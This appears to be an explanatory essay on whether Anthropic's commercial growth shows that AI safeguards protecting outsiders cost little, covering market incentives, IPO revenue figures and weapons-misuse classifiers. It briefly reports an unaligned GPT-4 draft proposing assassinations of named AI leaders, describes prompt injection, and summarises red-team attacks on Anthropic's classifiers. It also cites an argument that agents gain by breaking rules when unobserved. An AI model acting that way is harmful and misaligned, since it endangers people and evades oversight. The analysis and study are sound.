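# Does the growth of safety-branded AI labs show that protecting outsiders costs little?

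## Safeguards for buyers and safeguards for outsiders

Companies that develop large AI models and sell access to them limit what the models will do and how customers may use them. Some of these limits protect paying customers, while others protect outsiders, people who take no part in the sale, such as the possible victims of a cyberattack or a home-made weapon. Writers on AI governance have argued for years over whether competition between developers preserves or weakens the limits that protect outsiders.

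Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is important to that argument. It is a safety-branded lab, meaning a developer that markets its caution as a reason to choose it, and it has grown very quickly. Current models also refuse few ordinary requests. Whether the growth and low refusal rates show that developers can protect outsiders at little cost depends on which safeguards customers were paying for and how often the others interfered with anyone's use of the models.

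### Who gets the benefit

A buyer-protecting safeguard is a limit or feature whose benefit goes to the paying customer, such as reliability or privacy of the customer's data. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, imagines competing travel agencies that give their clients chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay for a more reliable model.

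A third-party safeguard is a limit that benefits people other than the developer and its customers. Refusing to help with weapons is one example, and monitoring traffic for cyberattacks is another. Most customers never ask for help with weapons, and the few who do don't want to be refused.

Many safety features protect both buyers and outsiders. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a brake fault. Failing brakes endanger both the people in the car and pedestrians. Drivers pay for good brakes out of self-interest, which also protects pedestrians at no cost to them.

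The nearest AI equivalent is resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email so that a model reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user. This resistance protects the user's files and money. It also protects outsiders. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* raises the possibility that an injected system causes a third party to lose money. A business that lets a model handle its payments will want this resistance whether or not it cares about outsiders.

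A single model can also serve its user well without protecting outsiders. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible to its user and then to be more harmless. A tester who used the model between the two rounds reported that it tried to satisfy every request, however vicious. When the tester posed as an anti-AI radical, it proposed assassinating leaders of the field and named them. The second round of training mostly served people other than the user, as well as OpenAI's reputation.

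This kind of split leads Guest and his co-authors to a general worry they call the "dangerous valley". Better alignment, by which they mean a system doing what its developer intended, can make a model safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it while it is still too risky for everyone else. Commercial demand gives developers a reason to make a model safe enough to satisfy the buyer, but the sale itself gives them no reason to make it safer than that.

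### The constraint asymmetry

The argument that competition treats the two kinds of safeguard differently has four steps.

1. Buyers pay for what benefits them, so a developer that improves a buyer-protecting safeguard can sell more or charge more.
2. Outsiders pay nothing, so a developer earns no extra revenue when it protects them better.
3. A third-party safeguard that blocks or burdens a buyer makes the product worse for that buyer and lowers demand.
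4. A developer with lower demand loses share to rivals that lack the safeguard, or drops the safeguard to keep up.

Competition therefore rewards safeguards that protect buyers and penalises those that protect third parties. "Constraint asymmetry" is a convenient name for this claim, not an established term, but the reasoning is well known and appears in the literature under at least three other headings.

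Economists call the harm a sale does to people outside it an externality. The closest early statement of the whole argument came in 2019 from Askell and her two co-authors, all of whom listed OpenAI as their affiliation. They wrote that markets reward product safety if customers can tell safe products from unsafe ones, but that companies will spend too little on preventing harm to people who never bought the product, because that harm doesn't affect the company in the same way. One of their examples is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, whose biases hurt the accused rather than the court that bought it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about tools that produce fake intimate images, whose prices don't reflect the harm to victims.

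A second heading is the alignment tax, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative, including developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to release the unaligned system, to the point where alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness. Christiano's two remedies are to find developers willing to accept the tax and to do research that lowers it.

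The tax measures how much safety costs, and the constraint asymmetry also concerns who pays the developer back. Training a model to follow instructions reliably is expensive, but customers cover the cost because the trained model is far more useful to them. Making a model refuse to discuss nerve agents might cost much less and still never earn anything back.

The third heading is natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI agents with weaker side-constraints will generally outperform agents with stronger ones because they have more options. An agent willing to break the law may rarely do so, but it gains an advantage on the few occasions when breaking the law would help and nobody would notice. A constraint that rarely changes an agent's behavior can therefore still be a handicap. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists, among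 the selection pressures on AI agents, developers and users who discard the agents that perform worse after release.

Two recent models make the selection argument more precise, and both have exceptions to it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, consider competing lineages of AI systems, some of which use resources to help humans. If the help makes humanity richer, every lineage gains, even those that did not help, while only the helpful ones give up resources. General benefits therefore cannot favour helpfulness. A reward aimed specifically at the helpful lineages can, for instance if humans choose to restore those systems first after a failure. A safety brand is, in effect, an attempt to collect such a reward. But someone has to identify the helpful lineages accurately, and Lo and Zhao point out that this takes effort that also benefits people who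 make none. For example, a customer who checks a developer's weapons safeguards before signing a contract also benefits the public, which does not pay for the check.

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) ran a simulation with agents built on language models. Each agent farms hops or barley, trades with a partner to make beer, and then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expanding its farm. A short written constitution guides these choices, and the agent revises it between rounds. Agents whose constitutions only told them to share disappeared quickly because selfish farms expanded faster. Agents that also refused to trade with selfish partners lasted longer before collapsing. The most durable were pragmatic enforcers, which share and exclude others only when enough of the population does the same. These toy economies provide little evidence about the size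 of any effect in the market for AI models. Chassang still extends the lesson to firms with costly principles, and suggests that a principle may last longer if firms can relax it in hard times.

### Where the steps are weak

The first step of the argument holds up well. In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies several competing businesses, and accidents cost those businesses money. Competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The developer may still spend too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. The model excludes catastrophic risks.

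The claim that outsiders pay nothing is too strong. An injured outsider can sue, complain to a regulator or talk to a newspaper, and each of these turns the outsider's harm into a cost for the developer or its customers. Askell and her co-authors think drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety because law and liability have raised the minimum standard. But these remedies work badly for the harms that third-party safeguards mostly address. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Lawfare adds that for very large harms, a company's liability is limited to what it can afford to pay, and the victims bear the rest.

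The fourth step assumes a tight market in which customers switch easily and small handicaps matter. A handful of rich developers might have enough slack to bear a small cost indefinitely. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes how Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled firms racing towards artificial general intelligence. In their model, more firms meant a smaller share of resources for safety. But a firm that could convincingly commit itself to caution would cause its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Its rivals would have to believe that it would stay cautious even when caution put it at a disadvantage.

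### What a safeguard costs

Competitive cost is the growth a developer loses because of a safeguard, compared with an otherwise identical developer without it. It has two parts:

competitive cost = overhead on every request + trigger rate × loss per trigger

Overhead is what the safeguard costs even when it isn't triggered. A classifier, for example, uses computing power on harmless traffic too, because it is a separate, smaller model that reads requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The trigger rate is the share of requests or deals in which the safeguard changes what the customer gets. The loss per trigger is everything the developer forgoes each time, including later business from a customer who leaves. Two examples from Askell and her co-authors show the difference. A speed limit on self-driving cars adds overhead because it slows every trip. Refusing to build a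 certain facial recognition system costs nothing until a buyer wants one, so its cost depends on the trigger rate and the loss per trigger.

As an invented example, suppose a developer sells a billion requests a month at one cent each, for $10 million. It adds a classifier that costs 1 percent of revenue to run, or $100,000 a month, and blocks 1 request in 1,000. If customers otherwise keep buying as before, the developer loses one cent on each of the million blocked requests, or $10,000, and the total cost is 1.1 percent of revenue.

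Now suppose that each customer spends $100 a month, and that one block in 1,000 annoys a customer enough to leave and take the next year's $1,200 elsewhere. A thousand customers leave each month. The blocks now cost $1.21 million, and the total is about 13 percent of revenue, even though the trigger rate has not changed. Benign refusals, or blocks of harmless requests, are the most likely cause of these departures, because the customer still has an honest task to get done somewhere.

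The average can also mislead when blocks are concentrated among a few customers. One block in 1,000 requests overall could mean that 99 percent of customers never see a block, while the remaining 1 percent, perhaps security researchers or biologists, have one request in ten blocked. A developer could then report a tiny refusal rate while driving away an entire profession.

In the other example, the same developer, with sales of $120 million a year, forbids a certain use of its model in its contract terms. It runs no classifier, so no requests fail and measured refusals are zero. A large buyer then offers $30 million a year if the developer drops the clause, and the developer declines. If it negotiated 1,000 deals that year, the trigger rate is again 1 in 1,000, measured per deal, and the safeguard has cost it a fifth of its potential sales. In a similar real case, Axios' *Safety guardrails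 loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused to allow its models in autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

The formula includes only losses. If a safeguard also attracts customers, that gain should be subtracted from the total, but it is very hard to observe because few buyers record why they chose one model over another. The cost also depends on whether rivals have the same safeguard. A law requiring every developer to use the same classifier would not change the overhead, but it would nearly eliminate the competitive cost.

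### Two readings of commercial success

On the low-cost reading, safety-branded labs grow because safeguards for outsiders cost little and may even help sell the product. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, summed up this view in a remark quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*: "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits the company's safety stance with helping it win over big business. Both statements are plausible, and both concern what buyers want for themselves. To a bank, a safe product is one that doesn't leak its records or invent its figures. This is the undisputed first step of the constraint asymmetry.

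On the fair-weather reading, safeguards for third parties last only while they cost the developer little and are rarely triggered. Growth then shows that the developer has not yet had to choose between the two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes this danger in *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), where he compares his decision not to release Claude in 2022 to the game in which two prisoners each gain by betraying the other. According to the accompanying text, the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is harsher. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

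Fast growth combined with cheap, seldom-triggered safeguards is what both readings would lead one to expect, so it cannot decide between them. Cases in which a safeguard visibly cost its developer something can. Three observations would count against the low-cost reading:

- A developer drops or loosens a third-party safeguard soon after it starts to cost sales.
- Customers leave in noticeable numbers for a rival whose model lacks the safeguard.
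- Of two developers with comparable models and prices, the one with fewer third-party safeguards grows faster.

Against the fair-weather reading one would want to see the following:

- A developer keeps a costly safeguard for years without loss of share.
- A developer gives up a large contract to keep a limit, and holds to the limit when the next such contract comes along.
- A developer tightens a safeguard after its cost has become plain.

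A developer that retrains a classifier to block fewer harmless requests and just as many dangerous ones has lowered the safeguard's cost without reducing protection for outsiders, so the change should not count as erosion. If a developer keeps a costly safeguard and shrinks, that is evidence against both readings as stated, and good evidence for the asymmetry. Chassang's pragmatic enforcers suggest a harder case, in which a developer suspends a safeguard under pressure and restores it once its rivals have adopted the same one. During the suspension, nobody could tell that developer from one that had abandoned the safeguard.

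## Anthropic's growth and what it can show

The view that protecting outsiders costs little rests mostly on Anthropic's growth, which people outside the company have been able to examine in some detail since October 2026. American law required Anthropic to publish a prospectus, a document that sets out a company's finances and risks for investors, before it first sold shares to the public in November. Until then, most public figures were run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and came from Anthropic's announcements or from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

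### Revenue to late 2026

Anthropic said in September 2025 that its revenue run rate had grown from about $1 billion at the start of that year to more than $5 billion by August. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version of its prospectus, made its booked revenue public on 26 October. TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026) gives $4.59 billion for the whole of 2025. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, against $1.16 billion a year earlier. A week later Anthropic added its third-quarter revenue, which Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) put at $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter. By subtraction, revenue was about $3.43 billion in the second half of 2025 and $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

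| Company and period | Revenue | Scaled to a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16bn | $2.3bn | Company, in the prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4bn | $5.6bn | Company, in the prospectus |
| Anthropic, fourth quarter of 2025 | about $2.0bn | about $8bn | Subtraction from the 2025 total |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | about $4.7bn | about $19bn | Subtraction from the half-year total |
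| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.56bn | $46bn | Company, in the prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96bn | $68bn | Company, in the prospectus |
| OpenAI, 2025 | not published | over $20bn | Statement by its finance chief |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | not published | $50bn or nearly $70bn | Unnamed sources, who disagree |

The 2025 total is the most reliable of these figures because American securities rules require an independent accountant to audit the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not accounts for part of a year. The 2026 figures are Anthropic's own, though the company has a strong reason to get them right because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. The regulator does not vouch for any of these figures, as a notice on the prospectus cover states.

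OpenAI is still private, so outsiders cannot check its revenue against a filing. Its finance chief said that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024, according to Sherwood News. The figures for autumn 2026 come only from unnamed sources. Axios put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI told investors in October it was at $50 billion and expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The two reports may measure different things. On either figure, Anthropic grew much faster. Its annualised revenue rose more than eightfold between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's rose between two and a half and three and a half times.

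Unnamed sources can be right. In August, Reuters cited one who put Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion at the end of July, and the third-quarter accounts fit that figure well. The accounts also suggest that sales grew only slowly in August and September.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, calculated that revenue grew 47 percent over the quarter, down from 144 percent the quarter before. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it was buying expensive computing power on short contracts.

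Investors bought the shares anyway. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated the previous day. Two days later Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks handling the sale had taken up their option on another 147 million, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price. The Paypers valued the company at $1.3 trillion at that close, or $1.8 trillion counting shares that people have rights to but do not yet hold.

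A share price reflects expected future profits, so someone who thought Anthropic's restrictions reduced its sales could still have bought at $83, expecting the rest of the business to make up the loss. The listing matters more because it helps Anthropic absorb costs that would bankrupt a poorer company. Nolan reported liquidity of $146.6 billion at the end of September, before the share sale.

Anthropic's legal form gives it a little more room to protect outsiders when doing so reduces profit. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects as well as those of shareholders. The seven founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. But the company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which puts it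 under pressure to grow. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, point out that Anthropic must pay for the contracts it can't cancel whether or not it uses the capacity.

### The argument from success

The constraint asymmetry is a claim about how competition affects cautious firms, and a critic can point to Anthropic, a cautious firm that has competed for five years. Its founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely. Anthropic released its chatbot after ChatGPT and took on restrictions that it could have skipped. If such restrictions were a serious handicap, the company should have fallen behind. Instead, it has grown faster than OpenAI, and its sales may already be larger.

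Three further arguments explain how caution could have helped. The first is Anthropic's own, the "race to the top". One lab adopts a safety practice and gains something from it, such as better recruits or a better reputation. Its rivals copy the practice to avoid looking worse. The first lab loses its advantage and has to find a new one, but by then the whole industry has adopted the practice.

Dario Amodei said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that Anthropic had invested early in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, although the work had no immediate commercial use. Some researchers joined the company because of it, he said, and other labs then built up their own teams. Safety policies followed a similar course. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to how dangerous its models had become,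 and within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks.

Amodei has also argued that businesses want models they can control. If so, research that makes a model follow its instructions more faithfully is both safety work and product work.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, makes the most general version of the argument, which is that constraints often create a product's value. An escrow agent, who holds the buyer's money in a house sale until both sides have done what they promised, is valuable mostly because of the rule against touching the money. Without that rule, the agent would have more options but no clients would hire them. Likewise, a coding assistant that never deletes files without permission is worth more than one that sometimes does, though the second has more options. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, whose selection argument treats extra options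 as an advantage, because they can be a drawback for anyone who has to trust an agent with money or files.

I think all of this is right about the cases it fits.

The escrow agent's rule protects the two people who pay for it, but not the neighbour whose view the new owner will block. Similarly, a model that stays within its instructions protects whoever gives them. If that person wants to attack a hospital's computers, better control makes the model more dangerous to the hospital. Amodei's point about business customers is therefore about safeguards that protect the buyer, as are most of the examples that make Millidge's argument persuasive.

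Some constraints protect outsiders and also create value for the buyer. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website doesn't want it explaining explosives to visitors, because the screenshots would embarrass the shop. But the shop cares about the refusal only while its own reputation is at risk, so it would be just as happy with a model that refused only on shop websites and answered freely elsewhere.

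A bank is a harder test because it is a likely victim of cyberattacks, so it gains when Claude refuses to help attackers. Yet it gains just as much if it buys its own AI from a rival and leaves other customers to pay for Claude's refusals. Lo and Zhao found this difficulty with general benefits, which cannot give the party that provides them an advantage over others. The bank would have to choose its supplier partly on principle, or join other banks in demanding the same refusals from every supplier.

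The race to the top does concern outsiders, since frameworks for dangerous capabilities exist mainly to protect them, but little of it depends on sales. In Amodei's interpretability example, researchers' choices about where to work both rewarded Anthropic and put pressure on rivals. This effect is real, and the constraint asymmetry as usually stated leaves it out. It should work best for practices that staff admire and customers never notice, such as interpretability research, which blocks nobody's request. It is less clear that rivals would copy a practice that loses them customers. Anthropic also seems unwilling to go first on the most expensive practice, a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by the company alone.

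### What buyers say they pay for

Anthropic explains in its prospectus how it wins business. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a passage describing people who try Claude for themselves, find it useful and then press for it at work, until whole organisations adopt it. The Paypers names Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as a particular source of demand. Neither explanation depends on safety in the sense of protecting outsiders.

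PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from the more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months, and that many customers have no long-term contract. A quarter of $33 billion split among five customers averages about $1.7 billion each. A safeguard that annoyed thousands of small users might barely reduce revenue, but one that drove away a single customer of that size would cut it by about 5 percent.

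Existing customers are also spending far more. Financial Express puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left. This is probably the best evidence in the filing for the low-cost reading, because these customers had a year to run into Claude's refusals and bought more. The figure leaves out firms that tried Claude, met a refusal and never became customers, and it doesn't show how much more existing customers would have bought from a less restrictive model.

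Investors in the labs run some of the best-known surveys of buyers. In 2024, Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions for companies. Among the reasons for switching models, security and safety came first at 46 percent, followed by price at 44, performance at 42 and added capabilities at 41. This is only weak evidence that safety attracts customers, because the survey combined security and safety in one answer. A technology manager who chose it was most likely thinking of leaked customer records, and the result doesn't distinguish that manager from one who cares about bioweapons. The gaps between the four answers are also too small to mean much.

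In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, however, only 11 percent of respondents had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Performance mattered more than price in those decisions. This loyalty weakens the fourth step of the asymmetry, which depends on customers leaving easily. It could also mean that an unpopular safeguard would take some time to reduce a lab's sales.

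Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and reported that security and cost had gained importance alongside accuracy and reliability. It found that OpenAI was the overall market leader, while Menlo found Anthropic ahead. Each firm found its own investment in front, though this needn't be bias, since they asked different people and measured different things. Buyers in both surveys talked about performance, cost and the security of their own data, all of which benefit the buyers themselves.

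### Why growth hides the cost of one safeguard

A rough account of a lab's growth has four parts:

growth = capability + price + buyer-protecting features − cost of third-party safeguards

Capability is the growth a lab gets from having better models than its rivals, and price is the effect of charging more or less than they do. The last term is the competitive cost. In reality these factors interact, but the simple sum is enough to show the problem, which is that published accounts give the left-hand side and very little of the right.

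Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026. One of the four parts of that growth, the effect of price, can be partly measured. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, or about 5 points of growth. That figure leaves out the extra usage that lower prices bring in. If we assume that buyer-protecting features added 8 points, capability could have added 45 points while third-party safeguards reduced growth by 1 (45 − 5 + 8 − 1 = 47). Capability could also have added 60 points while safeguards reduced growth by 16 (60 − 5 + 8 − 16 = 47). Revenue would be the same in both cases, although the safeguards would have almost no effect on growth in the first and would remove about a quarter of the company's potential growth in the second.

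A lab with much better models can therefore carry expensive safeguards and still outgrow everyone.

The same difficulty arises when growth slows. Mowshowitz attributes the third-quarter slowdown to several things: users disliked some of Anthropic's recent models, OpenAI's newest one was impressive, and a data-retention rule put some customers off Claude Fable 5. He also mentions claims that demand dips in that season. Only the retention rule concerns safeguards, and he doesn't estimate how much of the slowdown it caused. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could make customers delay or forgo purchases. Anthropic thus acknowledges that a limit might reduce sales, though companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus.

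A shortage of computing power also makes Anthropic's growth harder to interpret. Anthropic told investors that failing to secure enough computing power was a major risk, and it paid high prices for short-term capacity during the summer. When a lab can sell everything it can run, a customer who leaves over a refusal frees up capacity for someone else, so the lab loses almost nothing and the safeguard appears free. Once capacity catches up with demand, nobody is waiting to take that customer's place, and the same safeguard with the same trigger rate begins to cost money. The fair-weather reading predicts this pattern, with the chip shortage as the favorable condition.

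Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't solve the problem either, because the two companies differ in their models, prices, customers and sales staff, and OpenAI also trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. Measuring the cost of one safeguard would require offering the same model with and without it to similar customers at the same price. Labs could run that experiment on their own traffic. Researchers outside the labs have to look for times when a lab added, loosened or removed one safeguard while little else changed.

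### How fast a handicap works

How much a growth penalty matters depends heavily on its size. Suppose two labs start with equal revenue and are alike except that one has a safeguard that slows its growth every year. If the growth rates compound continuously, the time until the slower lab is half the size of its rival is

time to halve = ln 2 ÷ penalty ≈ 0.693 ÷ penalty

With a penalty of 2 points a year, that is 0.693 ÷ 0.02, or about 35 years. With a penalty of 30 points, it is about 2.3 years.

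A 2-point penalty would take 35 years to have a large effect, seven times as long as Anthropic has existed. Laws, technology and the companies would change many times over in that period, so someone could accept every step of the constraint asymmetry and still not worry about a penalty that small. A 30-point penalty would have the same effect within one or two generations of models. The low-cost reading amounts to a bet that the real penalty is near the small end of this range.

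The formula applies only to recurring losses. A lab that turns down one contract and then grows as fast as its rivals stays smaller than it would have been, but it doesn't keep shrinking relative to them. If the contract would have paid for more computing and therefore better models, the loss does compound, which is one reason for labs to fear it.

Neither penalty would be easy to see in Anthropic's accounts. Over a single quarter, a penalty of 2 points a year would have cost about $85 million of the $16.96 billion in revenue. A 30-point penalty would have cost about $1.3 billion, and without it revenue would have grown 58 percent that quarter instead of 47. That difference is large, but growth had just fallen from 144 percent to 47 percent, wholly or mostly for other reasons. A 30-point penalty would halve the company's relative size in little more than two years, yet it could be part of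 that drop without being visible in the totals.

Managers don't have to wait for any of this to happen. They can see a rival growing, guess that one of their own safeguards is to blame, and loosen it the same week. A safeguard can disappear from the market this way without any cautious lab losing share.

### Market share and average strictness

George Price, an American who worked on the mathematics of evolution, published an equation in 1970 that separates these two routes. It describes how the average of any trait changes in a population whose members grow at different rates:

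Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here the population is the labs in a market, and each lab counts in proportion to its share at the start of the period.

- z is the strictness of a lab's third-party safeguards on some scale, and z̄ is the average strictness across the market.
- Δz is the change in one lab's own strictness over the period, and Δz̄ is the change in the market average.
- w is a lab's growth factor, its revenue at the end divided by its revenue at the start, so a lab that doubles has w = 2. The average growth factor is w̄.
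- Cov(w,z) is the covariance of growth and strictness. It is positive when stricter labs grow faster and negative when they grow more slowly.
- E(wΔz) is the average of each lab's change in strictness multiplied by its growth factor, so that a change at a fast-growing lab counts for more.

The first term on the right records customers moving between labs, and the second records labs changing their own rules.

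Suppose Lab A has a strictness of 10 and 40 percent of the market, and Lab B has a strictness of 4 and the other 60 percent. The average strictness, weighted by market share, is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. Over the next year, A triples its revenue and loosens its safeguards from 10 to 7, while B doubles its revenue and keeps its strictness at 4.

The average growth factor is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4. The average of w × z is 0.4 × 3 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 × 4 = 16.8. Subtracting 2.4 × 6.4 = 15.36 gives a covariance of 1.44, and dividing that by 2.4 gives a first term of +0.6. For the second term, only A's strictness changed, so E(wΔz) is 0.4 × 3 × (−3) = −3.6, and dividing by 2.4 gives −1.5. The total change is −0.9, so average strictness falls from 6.4 to 5.5. Calculating the new average directly gives the same result, since each lab now has half the market and half of 7 plus half of 4 is 5.5.

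Customers in this market are buying from less careful labs on average than they were a year before, even though the cautious lab, A, grew from 40 to 50 percent of the market. Anyone who looked only at market share would have concluded that the market rewards caution. A's growth would have made up for its loosening only if A had stayed at 8.8 or above.

The equation only does the accounting, so the +0.6 doesn't mean that strictness caused A's growth. A may have tripled because its models were better, and might have grown 3.3-fold with looser safeguards. The result also depends on what goes into the strictness score. If the score included privacy guarantees and resistance to prompt injection, a lab that improved both while relaxing its weapons rules could get a higher score than before.

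The race to the top is mainly a claim about the second term. If A had kept its strictness at 10 and B had copied some of A's safeguards and moved from 4 to 6, the second term would have been +1.0 and the average would have risen to 8.0. A's revenue could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what A did with its safeguards as it grew and how B responded.

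## Classifiers against weapons misuse and their cost on ordinary requests

Anthropic runs classifiers that stop Claude from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. They are a useful starting point for learning what a lab gives up by protecting outsiders, because they exist almost entirely for that purpose and Anthropic's researchers have published how much computing power they use and how often they interrupt customers.

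### How the classifiers work

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, but the training sometimes fails, so the classifiers act as a second barrier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the original design. One classifier reads the customer's request. Another reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it, updates its estimate of the danger with each new piece of text, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Customers can start reading before the whole answer has been checked, which keeps the delay small.

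The "constitution" is a list of content to allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example conversations of both kinds, and the researchers train the classifiers on them. The allowed examples matter because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry would tend to block harmless chemistry too.

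The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered prizes of up to $15,000. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got it to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The prototype also refused many more requests than later versions did. On live Claude traffic, a retrained version raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed for each answer by 23.7 percent.

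These two numbers correspond to the trigger rate and the overhead in the formula for competitive cost, and at first the overhead was the bigger problem. Suppose a developer spends 40 cents of every dollar of sales on running its models. Raising that expense by 23.7 percent takes another 9.5 cents, even when the customer never mentions chemistry. A rival without classifiers could charge that much less.

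### How the overhead fell

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the overhead in stages. They first replaced the request classifier with one that reads the request and answer together, since an answer can look harmless without the question. The new system was harder to defeat but cost 50 percent more to run. They then added a smaller classifier that checks all traffic and passes the most suspicious tenth to the stronger one for a decision. The smaller classifier doesn't refuse requests itself, so it can be overcautious without annoying customers.

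If checking one exchange with the stronger classifier costs 1 unit, the smaller classifier costs about a third of a unit. The average cost per exchange is then

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

and the first check accounts for about 77 percent of it. The next step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns numbers from inside Claude into a danger score. Claude computes those numbers anyway while it writes, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic, which gives

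0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

or about one eighth of the previous cost. For the exchanges that the probe passes on, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the stronger classifier's.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Flagged on live traffic | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
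| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Small classifier first, stronger one second | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe first, stronger classifier second | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

The testers found only one serious weakness in the last design, so its lead over the middle two could be luck. Its savings are much clearer, since it costs 3.5 percent as much to run as the older classifiers. If the older classifiers still added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, the last design would add about 0.8 percent. This is a rough estimate because the classifiers in the two papers guarded different models. Still, the added cost is probably now too small to affect anyone's choice of supplier.

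OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, according to Cunningham and colleagues, with a low-compute filter for biological topics and a stronger check behind it. That further reduces Anthropic's competitive disadvantage, because its closest rival also runs classifiers.

### What the refusal rate measures

The 0.05 percent in the last row of the table means one request in 2,000. Anthropic measured it in December 2025 by running the new system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it flagged requests without blocking them. Some of the flagged requests may have been real attempts to get help with weapons, so the benign refusal rate on this traffic was at most 0.05 percent. The figure leaves out requests that Claude itself declined.

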